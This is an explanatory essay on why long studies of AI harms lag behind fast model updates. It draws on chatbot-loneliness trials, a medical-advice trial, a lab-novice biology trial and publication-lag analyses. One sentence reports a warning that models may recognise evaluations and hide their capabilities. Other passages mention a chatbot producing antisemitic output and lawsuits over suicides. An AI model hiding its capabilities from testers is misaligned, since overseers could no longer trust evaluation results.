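# Closing the evidence gap on fast-moving AI risks when long studies take too long

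## What the evidence gap is

In AI policy, the evidence gap is the difference between what decision-makers need to know about a current AI risk and what existing studies show about it. The gap is often wide because companies change AI products within weeks or months, while researchers must follow people for years to see lasting harm. This makes it hard to answer a regulator who asks, for example, whether a year of confiding in a chatbot makes people lonelier.

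To answer this question well, researchers would recruit a few thousand people and randomly assign some to confide in a chatbot and the rest not to. They would measure everyone's loneliness at the start and every few months for a year, then compare the two groups. By the time they published, the chatbot would probably no longer exist in the form participants had used. Developers replace the underlying model, rewrite its standing instructions, extend what it remembers about each user and adjust its safeguards. The term "model version" means the exact AI system studied, including its settings, instructions, memory and safeguards at that date. A year-long study usually spans several model versions.

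Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. The surveys ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and the paper appeared in September 2026, when the earliest answers were two years old. The researchers had no access to the company's internal records of model updates, moderation policies or design changes, and they write that they could not determine whether such changes had occurred. Anyone applying the findings to Character.AI today has to guess how much the product has changed since the surveys.

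### Study types and confounding

Zhang and colleagues ran a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly so that researchers can see which individuals changed, and sometimes in what order. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, used this design on almost exactly the question above, with adults in four Western countries. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that there were four surveys at four-month intervals, with 2,149 people answering at least one and 979 answering all four. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people whose social use had risen tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. But chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader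 measure of social connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on emotional isolation were small in both directions.

A repeated cross-section gives the same survey to a fresh sample of people each time, so researchers don't have to find anyone again a year later. This avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues had when they lost 63% of their participants, mostly because people had left the recruitment website. Repeated cross-sections can show that a country is growing lonelier while its use of chatbots rises, but not whether the people who took up chatbots are the ones who grew lonelier.

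Neither design establishes what caused what. The main obstacle is confounding, a misleading association that arises when a third factor affects both AI use and the outcome. For example, a man whose relationship ends might feel lonely and also start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. A survey would show his chatbot use and loneliness rising together, even if the chatbot had no effect on his loneliness. Folk and Dunn anticipated this and asked about major life events. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so there was little support for this explanation. But researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, and Folk cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other things could be changing in people's lives.

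Surveys that measure people once provide even weaker evidence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes nearly the reverse, with lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Chatbots may affect the two populations differently, or livelier older people may take up chatbots in Guangzhou while unhappier people seek out companions on the platforms that the Stanford researchers studied. The Guangzhou researchers write that their design rules out conclusions about cause.

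A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning people to conditions by chance. Breakups, shyness and spare time should then fall about equally in each group, so researchers can attribute later differences to the conditions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomised whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The trial therefore compared ways of using a chatbot, and did not test whether people would be better off without one.

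### Three forms of the gap

Data are missing or limited for some groups of people and some harms. The two year-long studies recruited adults, so they don't show what happens to teenagers, who use AI companions heavily. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it an urgent question whether chatbots help or harm people who are already severely lonely. The evidence also comes largely from high-income, English-language settings, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a 40-member expert panel that the General Assembly established in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate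 imagery as well documented, but finds limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

Another form of the gap arises when the data describe systems that have since been replaced. How much this matters depends on the type of risk. An out-of-date capability test still gives a usable lower bound, since newer systems are usually better. The United Nations panel, for example, cites tests in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) outperformed human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours, and adds that capabilities have improved since, so the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". But last year's estimate of how a system affects loneliness could be wrong in either direction, because a new version might be warmer and harder to stop using, or its developer might have trained it to encourage users to call a friend.

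How well an old finding applies to a new model depends on what caused the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that this lower contact accounted for much of the link with lower well-being. If the harm comes from losing time with other people, the finding may well hold after a model update, because using any version can take up that time. But if it comes from chatbots flattering their users, an update could remove the harm or make it worse. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right, because they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being it was supposed to link. The association was also small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about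 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

Another part of the gap is short-horizon evidence, which means findings from single sessions or from follow-up of days to a few months. Most of the randomised trials on companionship are of this kind. The trial by Fang and colleagues lasted four weeks and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed people for 21 days and found no significant effect on their social health. Neither result rules out a harm that takes six months to develop. Early benefits are just as hard to extrapolate. The United Nations panel writes that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human interaction can, but not every trial finds this. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes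 a student experiment in which a chatbot did no better than keeping a journal. Dunn, who has found that people feel good straight after a chat, calls momentary mood "the easy thing to test".

On loneliness, the researchers who dealt best with confounding followed people for only a few weeks, while those who followed people for a year did not randomly assign them to groups. Several of these studies also illustrate more than one form of the gap. For example, a four-week trial published in 2025 is both short and about a system that is now old.

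### Sudden risks and slow harms

A new hacking capability is present as soon as a model version is finished. An evaluator can give the system a program with a security flaw and see within hours or days whether it finds and exploits the flaw. Automated discovery of such flaws, which helps both attackers and the people who patch software, is one of the fast-growing abilities that the United Nations panel describes. Testing for it is hard, and the panel warns that models may recognise a test and could then hide what they can do. But when the next version arrives, the evaluator can run the test again and have a result while that version is still in use.

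Dependence and loss of skill take longer to measure because they are gradual changes in a person. A programmer who hands most of her work to an AI system does not lose her skills in an afternoon, and a user who chats with one every night may take months to stop seeing friends. More evaluators or faster computers will not speed up either change.

Long studies can measure slow harm when the product stays much the same. Cigarettes damaged people over decades, but a smoker in the tenth year of a study was smoking much the same thing as in the first. AI systems can change substantially during a study. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow to between three and eight times its starting value during a twelve-month follow-up. Software skill is a poor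 measure of how a chatbot treats a lonely person, but many people confide in the same general-purpose systems that write code.

A slow harm from a fast-changing product is therefore the hardest case. Suppose researchers ran the ideal trial and found that people who confided in a chatbot were lonelier after a year. Their loneliness would reflect the combined effect of every version they had used that year, in an order that no later user will repeat. A longer trial would catch slower harms, but its results would apply less to the current product. Cutting the trial to a month would make the results more current but miss the harm that prompted it.

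### How many people use chatbots in the meantime

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that these systems have spread faster than the personal computer did. In July, the United Nations panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI. The two counts may cover different products, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. The panel notes that the internet took about 15 years after the arrival of the World Wide Web to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

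Only some of these people confide in a chatbot, but the share is large where researchers have measured it. The panel estimates that at least 24% of adults in the United States use chatbots for therapy or companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI systems such as ChatGPT, based on an Elon University poll from May 2026. In the four countries that Folk and Dunn studied, between 26% and 30% of participants at each survey reported social use, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The definitions differ, so the rough agreement on a quarter of adults may be partly coincidence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions.

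Among a billion weekly users, a harm that affected one in a thousand would reach a million people. If the harm took a year to develop and another year to study, most of those people would have been harmed before the first result appeared.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers must either act on weak evidence and risk being wrong, or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. Two international assessments published in 2026 call this the "evidence dilemma".

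The stated purpose of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is to help policymakers through the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues argue that governments may entrench interventions that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The United Nations panel puts more weight on the risk of acting too late. It writes that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make ...". The two statements are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the safety report when it sets out the dilemma. They are better read as one formulation with unusually broad backing than as two separate findings.

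Neither body tells governments whether to act early or wait for more evidence, and how much evidence policy should require is itself disputed. The panel's mandate excludes policy prescriptions. That restriction did not apply to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who told governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists three responses. Two examine the AI systems, through harder tests that have them carry out tasks and through methods for inspecting what happens inside a model. Only the third, continuous measurement after release, would also track what happens to users, and the panel notes that AI producers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. It writes that existing evidence on how AI affects human flourishing and autonomy captures "snapshots" but not "the cumulative trajectory".

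## Finding where the time goes

A time budget lists each stage of a study, from the grant application to the published paper, with the months it takes and what has to finish before it can start. Researchers can use it to separate the months they spend waiting for decisions from the months they need to observe the harm.

An invented budget for the year-long trial of chatbots and loneliness might look like this:

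| Stage | Months | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | 9 | A grant agreed in advance for urgent questions |
| Ethics approval and recruitment | 4 | Applying for approval while the funder decides |
| Follow-up | 12 | Nothing, if the question is about a year of use |
| Analysis | 3 | Writing the analysis code before the data arrive |
| Peer review | 8 | Releasing the results before review |

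The total is 9 + 4 + 12 + 3 + 8 = 36 months.

Much of the first 13 months is waiting. While the funder decides, the team can write the ethics application and build the surveys, though it loses that work if the funder says no. Recruitment can be quick if any adult will do, but severely lonely teenagers are harder to find, and their parents usually have to consent. The first volunteer can start her year of follow-up while the team is still recruiting, but the study can't end until the last volunteer has finished.

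The team can shorten the final stages too. If it tests its analysis code during follow-up, it can run the code soon after the last survey. It can then post a preprint, a public version that no journal has reviewed, but policymakers may read mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

Follow-up is the stage that can't be shortened. Observing 1,200 people for a month yields as many person-months of data as observing 100 people for a year, but it provides no data on month six. The team could publish its three-month results while the trial continues, but those would apply only to three months of use unless the team had good reason to think that the early measurement predicts the later one.

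Suppose the team gets ethics approval during the nine months of waiting for money, recruits in two months, analyses the data in one and posts a preprint. The study now takes 9 + 2 + 12 + 1 = 24 months, and the 12 months of follow-up make up half of the total instead of a third.

### Changes of leader during a study

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 capability tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model has the highest score at each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

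At that pace, the lead would change about 22 times during the invented 36-month study. About 14 of those changes would come in the 23 months between the start of follow-up and publication. In the 24-month version, about eight would come between the start of follow-up and the preprint, seven of them during follow-up. These counts are based on the median length of a lead. The average is the same, so a few very long leads are not distorting the counts. Sixteen leads began and ended in the 784 days between Claude 3 Opus taking first place and GPT-5.5 Pro taking it, an average of 49 days each.

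A change of leader is only a rough proxy for what users experience. Most people do not switch to the leading model each time it changes, and someone who uses ChatGPT may notice nothing when an Anthropic model takes the lead. Epoch AI also counts a change of leader however small the margin. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 in October 2025 with a score of 150.48 against 150.00, although the confidence interval around each score is at least nine points wide. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

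The proxy can also miss changes that matter. For a study of loneliness, an update to a chatbot's instructions or memory may matter more than a better mathematics score, yet not change how models rank on a capability index. A log of the product's updates would track such changes better, but Zhang and colleagues had no access to one for Character.AI.

### The Oxford trial of health advice

Two trials that came out in February 2026 show that the models tested can be old even when follow-up is short or absent.

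Researchers led by the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about medical symptoms. The controlled study had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Those with AI help used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+ to work out which condition might explain the symptoms and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Bangor University (2026), which had researchers on the project, reports that the chatbots were no better than traditional methods. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes them as less helpful than search engines and prone to giving inaccurate and inconsistent information.

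OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so participants cannot have used it before then. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 9 February 2026, almost 21 months later. The researchers measured the decision each participant reached, which required no follow-up, so the whole interval was spent on the other stages and any delay before the team began using the model. By publication, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2, which scores 153.75 on Epoch AI's index, against 129.25 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

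Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites one critic, *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose, who pointed out that the findings came from only those three models.

How much this matters depends on why the participants did badly. Bangor University notes that the models excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge, and Axios attributes most of the wrong advice to how users asked their questions. Andrew Bean, the lead author, says in NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that interacting with humans is a challenge "even for top LLMs" (large language models, the AI behind chatbots). If a patient leaves out an important symptom, a model that asks better questions might help her more than one that knows more medicine.

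The trial therefore still supports the claim that a high score on a medical exam does not show that a chatbot helps patients. A regulator could reasonably cite it when requiring tests with real users. But the trial is poor evidence that today's ChatGPT is less useful than a search engine, since newer models may handle the conversation differently.

### The trial of laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied a different risk, that AI could give novices laboratory skills they might misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet either alone or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that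 together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

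The laboratory work ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The preprint is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Releasing the results took about three times as long as the laboratory work, even though the team wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group and did not wait for journal publication. Judging by Epoch AI's scores, the lead changed about four times in those 180 days.

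Hong and colleagues also let participants use new models as they arrived. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the final week. This kept the trial closer to what a real novice could use that summer, but the result reflects a mix of models, with the older ones in use for most of the trial.

The result is of little use as a lower bound for newer systems, because the estimate is compatible with AI giving no help at all. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models, the most capable ones available.

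Some of the obstacles they observed will probably last longer than others. In the molecular cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models frequently gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make far fewer of these errors, so this obstacle may already be smaller. But a better text model would not remove the difficulty of learning manual skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that people learn such skills more easily from a demonstration than from text.

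Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two trials had different tasks and participants, so the size of the contrast means little. Still, the contrast gives evaluators a reason to test people in a laboratory before drawing conclusions about what they can do there, and that reason doesn't depend on which model was current in mid-2025.

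### How old the models are when results appear

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif measured publication lag across a whole field in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). They collected 11,628 records dated between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, a database of medical research. For each study whose title or abstract named a model, they counted the time from the newest named model's release to the study's publication. The average lag rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. The median lag was 21 months for randomised trials, about the same as for the Oxford trial, and three months for preprints.

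Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families whose developers were still releasing updates, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other designs. The trials looked old overall because 62% of them had studied a discontinued family, such as GPT-3.5, compared with 16% of preprints. If this is right, researchers can reduce the lag by choosing different models, which is easier than shortening a year of follow-up.

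The evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Bin Tareaf and colleagues record each study as using the latest release in the model's family at the date of publication, whichever release the participants used. A trial that tested GPT-4 early and took two years to come out can therefore look more current than it was. A team that began with GPT-3.5 when it was the latest model, then took two years to publish, is recorded as having chosen a discontinued family. In both cases the method hides the effect of a slow study. The comparison among current families also rests on only 22 randomised trials, as the researchers acknowledge.

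*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines the choice of model more directly. It compares the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the testing took place, so delays after testing should not count. Across 12,668 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, and it was widening by about four points a year. For comparison, the paper gives a difference of 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart. But most papers do not state when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful teams that also use newer models, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the gap. Either way, researchers often start with a model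 that is already behind the best available.

Preprints recover some of the time that journals take. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints. Iacono picked the studies by hand, with AI help and no second reviewer, so the figures describe only those 40 studies. Some of them show that quick release does little for a study that is already out of date when it is written up. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, but the newest model in it was already about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

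### Orben and Matias on why the delay persists

A time budget takes the nine months of fundraising as given. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (*Science*, 2025), Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias ask why research on technology is so short of money and data. Orben works at the University of Cambridge, and Matias leads a laboratory at Cornell University that studies technology's effects on the public.

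According to the University of Cambridge's account, the paper describes a cycle. Technology companies spend too little on studying the harms of their products, so the work falls to universities and charities with a fraction of the resources. The companies also obstruct access to the data these researchers need. As a result, governments don't get strong evidence about cause and effect in time to use it, and they struggle to regulate. Companies that expect little regulation then have little reason to pay for safety research or release data.

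Matias adds that slow science can become an argument for delay. He says some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to safety research without causal evidence "which they also decline to fund". He compares this to how oil and chemical companies have exploited the slow pace of research.

Much of the avoidable time in the invented budget fits this account. A company could start the loneliness trial without applying for a grant, and it would know exactly when and how its chatbot changed. Outside researchers have to raise the money first and may never learn about the changes. But even a fully cooperative company couldn't shorten the year of follow-up. Orben and Matias explain why the follow-up so often starts late and why its results are hard to interpret, which are separate problems from its length.

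They argue that the parts fit together in this way, but they do not measure how many months each part adds. One exception is the laboratory-novice trial, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped to fund. But that trial concerned misuse by outsiders, so it is weak evidence that companies would pay to find out whether their own products make customers lonely.

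Orben and Matias recommend testing remedies while researchers are still gathering evidence of harm, and accepting weaker evidence as grounds to start those tests. This could save more time than speeding up any single stage. If a regulator waits 36 months for proof of harm and then commissions another 36-month study of whether a warning message helps, it gets its answer after six years. Running both studies at once would take three years, but the harm might turn out not to exist, and the remedy would have been tested for nothing.

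### Whether companies fix the faults people report

Defenders of the companies can reply that developers fix faults without waiting for peer review. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Axios also reports that several lawsuits allege ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological injuries, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken openly about fixing the company's models in response to such criticism. In its other example, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly used antisemitic language, and Musk then suggested that the company would address the problem.

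When someone finds a fault and the company removes it, the finding goes out of date, which may be a sign of success. Finding and fixing faults this way works best when they show up in a single conversation. Anyone can take a screenshot of an antisemitic answer, and the company can check the next day whether the chatbot still gives it. Companies rarely learn about slow harms this way. A woman who has grown lonelier over a year of evening chats can't tell how lonely she would have been without them, so she has no clear fault to report.

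Speed also matters less if the first report is a lawsuit over a death. Both of Axios's examples rest on what executives said about fixing their products, with no measurements from before and after the change. Outside researchers seldom supply such measurements. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. The Oxford and laboratory trials were outside checks on AI development, so Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, overstated the problem when she told Axios that the only checks "are internal to the firms themselves". But those trials reported on models that the developers had already replaced.

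The Oxford trial suggests a way to test whether OpenAI fixed the problem between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. If it did, people given the same symptoms and the newer model should make better decisions than people using a search engine. Higher scores on medical exams would not show that the problem was fixed, because the older models already did well on those.

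## Judging what a short study can show

A study that lasts a few weeks may produce results while people still use the model it tested, but those results may not hold for a year of use. A reader can better judge how far the results apply by checking what the researchers randomised, what they compared it with, how long they followed people, who dropped out, and which model version people used.

Four randomised trials of chatbots and social life show why these details matter. Two are the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues and the 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano. A third, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the chatbot's personality with a steering vector, a set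 of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by varying how much of the vector they added. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The fourth trial concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The longest lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants in the United States. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which affirmed the first group's views, stayed neutral with the second and challenged the third. A fourth group had no chatbot.

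| Trial | People and length | What the researchers assigned | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, topic, and memory | Relationship-seeking increased attachment, with no discernible effect on emotional or social health |
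| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, 21 days | Replika (a companion chatbot) or word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Lower satisfaction with social interactions in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group |

### What the researchers randomised and compared

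Random assignment supports a causal claim only about the difference between the assigned conditions. Guingrich and Graziano asked one group to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day and the other to play games such as Wordle for as long. They therefore tested whether Replika affects loneliness differently from such games. If both activities helped a little, and about equally, by giving people something pleasant to do each day, the trial would show no difference.

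According to Guingrich and Graziano, participants in all conditions of the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot caused these changes or they would have happened anyway.

The choice of comparison can also make a benefit in one group look like a harm in the other. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. The researchers also ran a study in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later. Compared with them, the people who had discussed their emotions for a month were no worse off, while those who had discussed politics were doing better. The gap may therefore have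 arisen because discussing politics helped people, not because confiding in a chatbot harmed them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

Readers should check a study's design themselves, since summaries can be wrong. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues for research on the long-term effects of chatbots, lists a 12-week study of Replika as a randomised trial, but Guingrich and Graziano describe the same study as surveys and interviews with 28 new users.

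### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. The link between time spent and loneliness is therefore observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

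Such a link could come from confounding or from loneliness leading people to chat more. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an assistant may contribute to a user's isolation, be a response to it, or both. Adjusting for people's initial loneliness helps, but a person can become lonelier during the trial for unrelated reasons and then chat more.

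To find out whether heavier use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use. They could ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for forty, then compare the two groups as assigned, whether or not everyone complied. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues that comes closer to this. Chandra's team encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as normal. The encouraged group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

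The Fang trial also shows why readers should look for the newest version of a preprint. The researchers released an earlier version in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. More than a year later, *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still cited the trial as finding that the assigned modes and conversation types influenced emotional dependence, although the current abstract reports no such effect.

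### Why a single survey cannot show which came first

Surveys of young people have the same problem and lack even the partial help a trial gives. Ibrahim and colleagues cite figures that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Those young people may well be more distressed than their peers, but a survey that asks each person once cannot show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first.

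Suppose a survey of 1,000 teenagers produced these invented results:

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confide in a chatbot | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Do not | 120 | 680 | 800 |

Distress is twice as common among teenagers who confide in a chatbot (30% compared with 15%). This table could arise if 15% of both groups were distressed to begin with and confiding in a chatbot then pushed another 30 of the 200 users into distress. It could also arise if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. In that case, 180 teenagers were distressed all along, and a third of them turned to a chatbot, compared with about a sixth of those who weren't distressed.

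If using chatbots made teenagers distressed, keeping them away from chatbots would prevent distress. If they were already distressed when they turned to chatbots, the same policy would take away something they had turned to, and perhaps leave them with nobody to talk to. Surveying 100,000 teenagers instead of 1,000 would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't help show which explanation is right.

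A longitudinal study could show whether the extra 30 became distressed before or after they started using a chatbot, though it would not rule out confounding. The single survey would still show a school that six in every hundred pupils were both distressed and confiding in a chatbot, so the quality of the chatbot's response to them would matter whatever caused their distress.

### Novelty and the length of follow-up

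People often respond strongly to something new and then get used to it. Kirk and colleagues measured this novelty effect by asking participants to rate the chatbot after every conversation. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking variants and grown to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. A one-session study would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking variants, and developers commonly train models on ratings of this kind.

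Some effects appear only with repeated use. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about six points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect a month after a single session. Repeated use is also worth studying because, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, the same behaviour can mean different things depending on how it is spread over time. Someone who raises depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, but someone who raises them once a week for ten weeks may be in trouble, even though no single conversation would look alarming.

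A trial's findings can also depend on when its last survey takes place. Guingrich and Graziano found that people assigned to Replika wanted company and support more than the word-game players did on days 7 and 14. The difference had disappeared by day 21. If the trial had stopped after two weeks, they would have reported that chatting with Replika leaves people wanting more human contact. The early difference may have been a novelty effect, or it may have been chance, since they compared the groups on several measures at several dates.

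The end of a study can affect participants' answers. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt that their conversations were finished. This sadness rose over the month, and more steeply with relationship-seeking chatbots, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The rise could be a sign of growing dependence or an ordinary reaction to the end of something enjoyable. Two more months of follow-up with continued access would help to distinguish these explanations.

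The same caution applies to their most striking estimate. They classed 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. But each person's trend in wanting the chatbot came from only four weekly answers. They also used a one-sided statistical test, which tests for an effect in only one direction and so reaches significance more easily.

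### Who dropped out and who took part

Randomisation makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them different by the end. Suppose a chatbot makes ten people in a group of 100 much lonelier, and those ten quit because they feel too low to fill in surveys. The 90 who remain look no lonelier than the comparison group, and the researchers report that the chatbot did no harm.

Guingrich and Graziano lost 28 of their 183 participants, 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the word-game group. They analysed only the 155 who finished, following the plan they had registered in advance. The similar dropout numbers are reassuring, but the people who left may still have differed between the groups. The word-game players might have quit out of boredom and the chatbot users because the conversations upset them.

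Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who had at least one conversation, far more than the 37% Zhang and colleagues kept in their year-long survey, and dropout did not differ between conditions. A 9% loss can still matter when researchers are looking for very small effects. If those who left the relationship-seeking group had ended up half a standard deviation worse off than those who stayed, and those who left the other group had not, the true average effect would be about 0.04 standard deviations worse than reported (0.09 × 0.5), though there is no sign that this happened.

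Payment keeps people in a trial but also makes their use less natural. Guingrich and Graziano paid bonuses for using the assigned app on at least five days a week. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a final survey said they had kept using Replika, while 40 of 65 word-game players said they had kept playing their game. Many participants evidently would not have chosen an AI companion themselves, and the harm that worries regulators may fall mainly on people who would. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

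### Which model version people used

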